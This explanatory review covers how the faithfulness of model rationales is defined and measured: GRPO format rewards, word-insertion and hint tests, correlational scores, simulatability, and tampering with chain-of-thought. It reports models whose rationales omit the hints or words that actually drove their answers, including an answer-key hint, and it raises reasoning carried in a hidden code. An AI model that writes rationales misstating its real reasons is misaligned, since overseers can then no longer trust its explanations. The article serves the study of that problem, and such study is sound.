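# Format rewards and the faithfulness of explanations written by language and vision-language models

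## What is a faithful explanation, and what does a format reward check?

A rationale is the free-form text that a language model writes to explain its answer, either before or after giving it. Since early 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write rationales. The model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Part of the reward is often a format reward, which depends only on the output's form. A program checks that the reasoning sits between the required tags, or that it contains an evidence marker, such as a citation number or the coordinates of a box on an image. Developers use format rewards for both text-only models and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually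 led the model to its answer, and a well-formed rationale may not be faithful.

Suppose a user shows a vision-language model a photograph of a man on a tennis court, with a racket in his right hand and a ball in his left, and asks what he is holding. The model fills in the required tags, gives the coordinates of a box around the right hand, writes that a handle and strings are visible there, and answers "a tennis racket". The box is in the right place and the answer is correct. The user then blacks out the area inside the box and asks again. The model still answers "a tennis racket", presumably because it can infer this from the net and the white lines.

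Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small models to answer questions about video clips in steps that each cited a time span and a box. They then blacked out either the cited boxes or, for comparison, boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. On NExT-QA, which has questions about everyday videos, hiding the cited boxes changed 2.3 percent of the correct answers, and hiding the comparison boxes changed 2.1 percent. Yet about six in ten of the cited boxes matched an object detector's boxes, compared with fewer than two in ten randomly placed boxes. On CLEVRER, which has computer-generated clips of colliding objects, hiding the cited boxes changed 9.7 percent of the correct answers, and hiding the comparison boxes changed 4.5 percent.

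The NExT-QA result could mean that the models ignored the cited boxes, or that they used them and, once the boxes were blacked out, found the same object in another frame. The objects appeared in 14 of the 16 frames, and a citation covered only two. The tennis example is ambiguous in the same way. Blacking out the boxes shows only that the answer did not need the region cited in the rationale.

### Faithful, plausible, consistent, grounded

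In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Most later work relies on this distinction. A model trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce similar text, but that text may have no connection with how the model reached its answer. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

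Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They argue that usefulness does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no verdict because every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model's reasoning. They call instead for a measure of how faithful an explanation is.

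A rationale can also be consistent, meaning that its conclusion agrees with the model's answer, and grounded, meaning that its claims about the image or source text are true. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found failures of both kinds behind correct answers. One of their models concluded "lamp" in its rationale but answered "box". On another picture, it falsely wrote that no paths were visible, then gave a correct answer that contradicted that statement.

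Variations on the tennis photograph show how the properties come apart. In every row below the model's answer is "a tennis racket".

| Rationale | What produced the answer | Plausible | Consistent | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "His right hand grips a handle with strings above it, so it is a racket." | The court | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "His right hand grips a bright orange racket." (The racket is white.) | The court | Until someone checks | Yes | No | No |
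| "There is a ball in his left hand, so he is holding a ball." | The court | No | No | Yes | No |
| "This is a tennis court, and people on tennis courts hold rackets." | The court | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The umpire's chair means a tennis match, so it is a racket." (The chair is a stepladder.) | The stepladder, which the model took for a chair | Until someone checks | Yes | No | Yes |

No row describes a rationale that is both fully faithful and inconsistent. A rationale that names the real cause but reaches a conclusion other than the answer still misreports the last step, so an inconsistent rationale is always at least partly unfaithful. A consistent rationale is not necessarily faithful, as the first two rows show.

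This distinction also matters for measurement. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used rationales written by larger models to train models to judge whether a picture is persuasive. Grounding and consistency improved, but both showed a trade-off with a third measure, which is how much the decision changes when someone alters the visual evidence that the rationale identifies.

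### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers have used "faithful" in two senses. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls the first explanatory faithfulness. A rationale is faithful in this sense if it reflects how the model made its decision, and so names the factors that drove the answer. The second, causal faithfulness, also requires the answer to depend on the rationale, so that a different rationale could have led to a different answer.

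*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the explanatory sense with a short story. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses helpfulness. The experimenter then adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model switches its answer to taking credit. Since nothing else changed, the added word must have caused the switch. A faithful rationale for the new answer therefore has to mention the secrecy, because a rationale without it omits the cause of the switch, however sensible it sounds.

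Which sense of faithfulness applies depends on whether the model writes its explanation before or after its answer. A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on those before it. Text that comes after the answer therefore cannot have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) states that only reasoning produced before the answer can be causally faithful. The explanatory question applies wherever the explanation appears, but the causal question applies only to reasoning that comes before the answer.

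Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee either kind of faithfulness. If an experimenter replaces the model's sentence about the handle and strings with "he is holding an umbrella", and the model then answers "an umbrella", its answer depends on the text. But the court may still have prompted the original sentence, in which case the model relied on a rationale that names the wrong evidence. An explanation written after the answer can also correctly name the court as the evidence without having influenced the answer.

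The 2024 paper gives two reasons to measure the senses separately. First, a capable model may solve many tasks without writing any reasoning, and on those tasks it is hard to make the answer rely on the text. Second, a model may rely on text whose words have lost their ordinary meaning, either because usage drifted during training or because training favored a hidden code. The answer would then depend on the rationale, but a human reader would learn little from reading it.

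Both senses rest on the fact that the computation that produces an explanation need not be the one that produced the answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out that the two computations might not share parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They conclude that existing tests, which examine only outputs, do not measure faithfulness.

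### How GRPO turns a score into training

Most of the training at issue here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in a paper on a mathematical model called DeepSeekMath. For each question the model samples a group of G complete outputs, known as rollouts. The scoring rule gives the i-th rollout a reward r_i. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

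$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

The result, A_i, is the rollout's advantage. The tiny constant δ only prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above the group's average, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each update keeps the model from changing too much at once, and most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average as the estimate.

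Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes disproportionately large advantages on questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right. Take eight rollouts and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 2.6. If every rollout earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on what the model learns about the score. *OR Else* (2026) observes that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are.

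Standard GRPO applies one advantage to all the tokens of a rollout. The answer's reward therefore counts for or against the rationale too, regardless of how much the rationale contributed to the answer.

### The reward that others copied

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, supplied the template. For tasks with checkable solutions, its reward is the sum of two scores with equal weight:

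$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The answer reward checks the final result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a program against test cases. The format reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between designated tags. The paper presents the tags as an aid to interpretability because they separate the reasoning from the answer and make it easier to analyze. The tags do make the reasoning more legible, but the format reward does not check its content.

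In a group of four rollouts, one might have a correct answer with correct tags (reward 2), one a correct answer without tags (1), one a wrong answer with tags (1), and one neither (0). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because the answer and the format have equal weight, a wrong answer with tags earns the same reward as a correct answer without them. Once the model has learned to produce the tags every time, all four rollouts get the same format score, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only differences in answer correctness affect the advantages.

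Later work on images and video kept the same reward structure but weighted the terms differently. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) cite DeepSeek-R1 as their precedent and multiply the format score by an adjustable coefficient. Kancheti and colleagues give the answer and the format half the weight each in their baseline. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy give the answer full weight and add half a point if a program can parse the model's chain of steps, including the boxes. None of these format terms depends on whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

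### What a reward can check

A scoring rule can go further than tags. The possible checks, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. The tags are present and in order. A few lines of code can establish this, and the tennis rationale would pass with nonsense between its tags.
2. An evidence marker is present. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, award half a point if the reasoning contains at least one box, which their program recognizes as four integers separated by commas. They acknowledge that this does not constrain what the box contains. A box around the sky would earn the half point.
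3. The marker is in the right place. For this the scorer needs a reference, usually a box that a person drew beforehand. Kancheti and colleagues pair the model's boxes with the annotated ones and score their overlap, so that surplus boxes and missing ones both cost points. A box around the man's right hand passes, even if the text beside it calls the white racket orange.
4. The claim is true of the evidence. In the same work a second vision-language model looks at the image and marks each sentence of the reasoning as correct or incorrect, skipping those that make no visual claim. The reward is the share of correct sentences. The original tennis rationale would get full marks.
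5. The answer depends on the evidence. Here the scorer has to intervene, that is, deliberately change something and run the model again, because one rollout cannot reveal what the model would have answered otherwise. Cheah and colleagues build a reward on this principle for text: they insert a word into the question, see whether the decision changes, and reward the model if its rationale mentions the word when the decision changed and omits it when the decision did not. Under the corresponding check for images, which hides the man's hand, the tennis rationale fails.

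Only the checks for tags and for the presence of a marker are format rewards. The checks for location and truth test grounding. They are limited because, as Jacovi and Goldberg noted in general terms, reference labels record what people think a model should use, so a reward for matching an annotator's box teaches the model to point where an annotator would. Consistency is not on the list because a judge can compare a rationale's conclusion with the answer without seeing any evidence.

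A model can pass a strong check and still fail a weaker one. One of the models that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested on CLEVRER put only 15 percent of its boxes on the object it named, yet hiding those boxes overturned 6.9 percent of its correct answers, compared with 3.8 percent for random boxes. The difference vanished on clips where the random boxes landed on another object instead of empty background. For this model, hiding any object overturned about as many correct answers as hiding the cited one. Testing only whether its answers depended on the boxes, without checking where the boxes were, would have made its explanations look more faithful than they were.

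Dependence on the evidence does not establish causal faithfulness either. On CLEVRER, models that wrote no reasoning also lost more correct answers when the annotated evidence was removed than when other regions were. A rationale may therefore correctly identify evidence the answer depends on, even though writing the rationale had no effect on the answer.

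## How can changing the input reveal whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers usually cannot find out why a model gave a particular answer, so most tests of explanatory faithfulness change the input in a way that could change the answer. They then check whether the rationale mentions the change. In the story of Jordan, adding "secretly" changed the answer, so a faithful rationale had to mention the secrecy. These tests require only the model's inputs and outputs, but they cannot establish causal faithfulness because the experimenter never alters the rationale itself.

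### Inserting words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test, which has four steps:

1. The model reads an example and gives an answer and a rationale.
2. The experimenter inserts a word or a short phrase into the example and runs the model again.
3. If the answer stays the same, the experimenter tries another insertion.
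4. If the answer changes, the experimenter looks for the inserted words in the new rationale. If none of them appear, the rationale counts as unfaithful.

One example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first leaves the second open, because not all men are tall. When the experimenters changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the color.

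The experimenters took the inserted words from a list of random adjectives and adverbs and from an editor, a second model they had trained to fill gaps in a text with words that suit a given answer. They tried four words from each source at each of four positions. They tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained on explanations written by people. Besides e-SNLI, they used CoS-E, which has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and ComVE, in which a model picks which of two sentences makes no sense. The ranges below cover four ways of training the model, with both sources of words combined.

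| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the rationale omitted it | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column does not give the share of the models' ordinary rationales that are unfaithful, because the experimenters were searching for failures. They note that trying more insertions could find more. A simple word search could also have missed paraphrases of the inserted word, but they found none when they read 800 cases by hand. A harder problem is that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues presume that this is rare and expect the rationale to mention the word anyway, because inserting it changed the answer.

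Adding random words to the input can expose influences that nobody would guess. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether the sentence implied that the man was outdoors. The model assigned 99.8 percent probability to "neutral", meaning that the sentence left the matter open. When they added the word "greyish" to describe the building, it assigned 93.8 percent to "yes". Its rationale was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the building's color.

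*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a changed answer in a single run proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same input from one run to the next. Siegel and colleagues avoid most of this problem by always taking the model's most probable next token.

### Rebuilding the input from the rationale

In the second test in the 2023 paper, the experimenters construct a new input from the rationale and run the model on it. If the rationale gives the model's real reasons, those reasons alone should lead the model to the same answer.

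One test uses ComVE, where the model must pick the nonsensical sentence from a pair, and replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", the model correctly picked the sentence about monkeys and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When the experimenters then paired that explanation with "Monkeys have long necks", the model picked its own explanation as the nonsensical sentence.

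Most rationales in e-SNLI follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y could be used as the new pair of sentences if each was a full sentence. This worked for 39 to 45 percent of the examples. The model changed its answer on 8 to 10 percent of all examples, or about a fifth of those that could be rebuilt. (The paper's text gives up to 14 percent, but no figure in its results table is above 9.7.) On ComVE, every example could be rebuilt, and the model changed its answer on 23 to 40 percent.

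These rates are hard to compare with those of the counterfactual test. The method is also hard to apply to other datasets because each needs its own rules for rebuilding an input, and the experimenters could not write any for CoS-E. Some failures may also occur because the rebuilt inputs are unfamiliar to the model. ComVE usually pairs closely matched sentences, so a sentence paired with a rationale may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

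### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted cues that favored a particular answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, describe this as a common approach to measuring faithfulness. The experimenter asks each question with and without the cue, keeps the cases where the cue changed the answer, and checks whether the model's rationales in those cases mention the cue. If a cue changes 50 of 200 answers and 40 of those 50 rationales never mention it, the failure rate is 40 in 50. The other 150 questions provide no evidence because the cue did not visibly affect their answers.

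*Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hints, adapted from Chen and colleagues (2025), that all pointed to a wrong answer. One invoked a Stanford professor, one placed the favored answer in position A every time, and one claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key. All six hints favored the same wrong answer for a given question, so differences between hints could not come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others. The hints were worded more explicitly than in the earlier set. According to the paper, this may make models both change their answers more often and acknowledge the hint's influence more often in their rationales, so failure rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

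Models' explanations often leave out even an obvious hint that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that added a statement such as "the answer is C" to the prompt and asked models to justify their choice. The models usually chose that answer and argued for it. They almost never mentioned the hint's influence, although they would often have answered differently without it.

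Hints are more informative than random adjectives in one respect, because an overseer would want to know if a model had copied from an answer key, and the model might have learned not to say so. But a hint can test an explanation only if it changes the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models increasingly resist hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A low count of hints that were used but not mentioned could then mean that the model discloses them more often, or only that they influence its answers less often.

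*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and checks whether rationales that fail the hint test pass a different one. A rationale can describe real steps and leave out one influence, but if that influence is a hint that changed the answer, the reader needs to know about it.

### Why counting mentions is not enough

The counterfactual test and the hint test both examine only additions that changed the answer, so a model can pass by mentioning everything. Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out that a rationale that repeated the entire input word for word would never fail the counterfactual test. Such a rationale would not show the reader which words mattered.

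Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, left influential inserted words out of its explanations in 24 percent of cases on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 29 percent on e-SNLI. The lower rate on ECQA may not mean that those explanations were more faithful. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

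Siegel and colleagues' alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), includes insertions that had little or no effect. It also measures influence by degree. For each insertion the experimenter records the probability that the model gives to every possible answer y, before the insertion (P) and after it (Q), and computes the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

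This distance is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model goes from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. On a yes-or-no question, an insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can change the model's answer, yet the distance is only 0.02. Raising the probability from 1 to 49 percent leaves the answer unchanged, but the distance is 0.48. The CCT score is the correlation between these distances and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. It is positive when rationales mention influential words more than others, and zero when there is no relationship. Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on e-SNLI and only 0.08 on ECQA, the opposite of the simpler test's result.

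CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always disclose. In 2025 Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed Phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose an experimenter makes 200 insertions, half of which change the answer:

| | Rationale mentions the word | Rationale omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 70 |
| Answer stayed the same | 20 | 80 |

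The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. To compute it, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 80 - 70 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 50 \times 150}} \approx 0.12$$

The model would score 30 percent on the counterfactual test because it mentioned 30 percent of the influential words. The phi coefficient is low because the model also mentioned 20 percent of the words that had no effect, so its mentions carry little information. If it mentioned 90 words in each row, it would score 90 percent on the counterfactual test, but phi would be zero. If it mentioned 90 words in the first row and 10 in the second, phi would be 0.8.

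Across the models, datasets and prompts that Siegel and colleagues tried, Phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variance in CCT, and the original counterfactual test for 9 percent. But Phi-CCT depends heavily on how often insertions change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. At that rate, a model that mentions 30 percent of influential words and 20 percent of the others would have a coefficient of about 0.03. If half of insertions changed the answer, the coefficient would be about 0.12, although the model's rationales would distinguish the two kinds of word equally well. When influential words are rare, unnecessary mentions lower the coefficient more than omissions do, so simply telling a model to be brief can make it look more faithful.

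To remove this effect, they ask the same model for rationales of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the share of influential words that the rationales mention against the share of other words mentioned, and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the mentions don't indicate which words were influential, and 1 means they separate the two kinds of word perfectly. Within each family of models, larger models did better. However, the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, which create little incentive to conceal how an answer was reached.

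Phi-CCT can still be near zero for recent models, as Cheah and colleagues found when they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B before training them for faithfulness.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both kinds of score to images. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and another model checks whether the rationales mention it. On about 5,300 pairs of images, eight vision-language models scored between 0.86 and 0.96 out of 1 on the simple test. The formula almost guarantees high scores because it counts a failure only when the answer changes and the rationales omit the object, then divides by all the examples, including the majority where the answer stays the same. The correlational scores were much lower, averaging 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets when the models explained their answers afterwards, and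 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first.

Explanations written after an answer appear more faithful than reasoning written before it, but part of the gap may be noise. As a control, the experimenters had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned first, 8.0 percent of its answers changed anyway, compared with 13.8 percent when an object was removed. When it answered first, 3.6 percent changed in the control and 9.4 percent changed after a removal. If an answer would have changed without the removal, a rationale can't correctly name the missing object as the cause, and such changes were more common when the model reasoned first. In text, the order has no consistent effect. Llama 2 70B had a higher CCT score on e-SNLI when it explained afterwards, and on ComVE when it explained first.

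### Letting the model edit its own input

An experimenter can also ask the model to choose the change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates this self-consistency check with a résumé. Llama 2 70B judged a candidate unsuitable for a senior software job. When asked to change at most five words so that it would say yes, it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. The edit implies that the biology degree was the reason for the refusal. The researchers then submitted the new résumé in a fresh session, and the model said yes. A fresh session is necessary because the original conversation still contains the request for a résumé the model would accept, and the model might say yes for that reason alone.

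In another test, the model lists the words it needs to decide, or blacks them out itself. If the explanation is faithful, the model should answer "unknown" once those words are gone. A model could pass by blacking out the whole text, though the experiments found no case of this.

The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits reliably changed its answer only on film reviews, and its lists of important words were faithful only on two other tasks. For judging whether a review was positive, the most faithful type of explanation was the edit for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral 7B and the blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues add that a failed check does not prove that a model cannot explain itself, because a different prompt might have succeeded.

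*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran the editing version on ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often a model's edit changed the model's own answer, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
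| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI | Llama | 20% | 88% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points, and Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. The increase could also come from larger models being better at writing and reading. A model that writes well can turn a hostile review into a friendly one, and a model that reads well will then classify it as friendly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledged that a model could be self-consistent by imitating people well as both writer and reader, without using any information about itself.

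*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) supports the less interesting explanation. It found a trade-off between making an edit that flips the answer and keeping that edit small. When the size of the edit was left up to them, models made changes so large that the answer was bound to flip, which reveals little about the smallest change that would have flipped it.

One of Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts had the model identify the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits were usually smaller than under the basic prompt and fell more often on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But the explanations were hardly more faithful, since the edits changed the model's answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent under the basic prompt, averaged over all models and both tasks.

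### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The observer, who may be a person or another model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the model's answer to the altered question. The observer then sees the explanation and predicts again. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. An explanation can state a general rule for the observer to apply to a new case, so it doesn't have to contain any particular word.

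Because an observer who is already nearly always right has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they eliminate a net 30 percent of the errors (0.06/0.20), so the Normalized Simulatability Gain is 30 percent.

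Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a real record, such as a heart patient's or an employee's, and asked for a prediction. The altered question used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which kept the alterations realistic. Five models, some also among the 18, served as observers. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent after normalization, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

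An explanation might help just because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To rule this out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations still gave gains of 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own. A model with no access to the one it was explaining could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Only the remainder is good evidence of self-knowledge. The explanation as a whole may still be accurate, since different models may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

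In 6 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Inconsistent answers from the models cause part of the shortfall. Even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 78 percent. The measured gain was 36 percent, so inconsistency does not explain most of the gap.

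*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. Five observer models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B would behave on altered versions of an input. The observers did no better with the Qwen models' ordinary explanations than with the transcript alone. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. That seems likely, because open-ended behavior has no short list of features to consider, whereas a patient's record has about ten, and an explanation that names the decisive one gives the observer most of the information needed.

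People benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations increased people's sense of understanding the model far more than their ability to predict it, which is the danger Jacovi and Goldberg saw in plausible explanations.

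Model judges gained much more in the same study, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. Some of this gain may have come from guessing more often rather than predicting better, because the judges could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weak judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations, below the 50 percent expected from chance. The results also depended on how the experimenters altered the questions. Volunteers gained 6 points when the new question added background facts and lost 2 when GPT-3.5 had written it.

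### What these tests miss

Each test covers only the factors that someone thought to vary. The word-insertion tests add adjectives and adverbs, usually one at a time, and don't test the nouns already in the text. The hint tests cover only the hints on the experimenter's list, and Mayne and colleagues' records vary only in the columns of a table. If a model judges X-rays partly by the typeface of the hospital's label, and nobody changes the typeface, its rationales can omit the label and still get a perfect score. Atanasova and colleagues warn that a model could pass both of their tests and still write unfaithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues note that a model might be candid about everything except the reasons people would disapprove of, in which case tests on everyday questions would overestimate its faithfulness.

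The counterfactual test can also miss small influences. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent, and each of three details in a question would lower it by 8 points. No single detail changes the answer, so the test ignores all three, even though together they lower "yes" to 46 percent and reverse the decision. Phi-CCT has the same limitation, because it too records only whether the answer changed. It also treats a detail that nearly changed the answer as having no influence, so a rationale that accurately mentions that detail scores lower.

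CCT can detect such shifts when the probabilities are available, but it works less well when the reasoning comes before the answer. Once the model has written an argument for "yes", it usually gives "yes" a probability close to 1, so the inserted word may barely change the final probabilities. The word may have had its effect earlier, by influencing which argument the model wrote.

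## How can changing the explanation reveal whether the answer depends on it, and how far can the tests be trusted?

To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, an experimenter must change the reasoning but keep the question the same. If a model reasons that the man on the tennis court is gripping a handle with strings above it, the experimenter can delete, falsify or reword that sentence and see whether the model still answers "a tennis racket". Such tests give evidence about causal faithfulness.

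### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four interventions that later researchers have kept using. Each tests for a different way written reasoning could fail to explain the model's answer.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer | The model already gives the answer it gave after the full reasoning |
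| Adding mistakes | Replaces one sentence with a false version and lets the model continue from there | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning and lets the model continue | Accuracy falls, which suggests that the exact wording carried information a reader would miss |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with a row of dots | Accuracy rises above its level without reasoning, which suggests that the extra tokens gave the model room for steps it did not write down |

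In one algebra problem, 30 percent of a fictional population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2 percent. When the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent instead. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning.

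The experiments used an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's answers with full reasoning differed from its answers without reasoning more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing it hardly changed accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden steps or a hidden code. The model also relied on its reasoning in some cases where reasoning barely helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, but cutting it short changed more answers than on any set except algebra.

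On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can often answer confidently without reasoning, so the reasoning text influences their answers less.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a 2023 chat model whose reasoning averaged four sentences. The interventions have also changed. Lanham and colleagues tested whether dots improved accuracy across a whole dataset, while *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaces the later steps of a single chain of reasoning with dots and counts those steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. If dots never change a model's answers, the model passes the original test and fails the newer one, so "filler" results from different papers may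 not be comparable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied the newer version to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model. It examined only cases where a hint had changed the answer and the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. The results depended on how the experimenters gave the hint:

- When black squares marked the favored option, replacing the reasoning with dots changed up to 72 percent of the answers.
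- When the hint was a professor's opinion, it changed fewer.
- When a metadata tag stated the answer, it changed almost none, except for Qwen on one of the two datasets.

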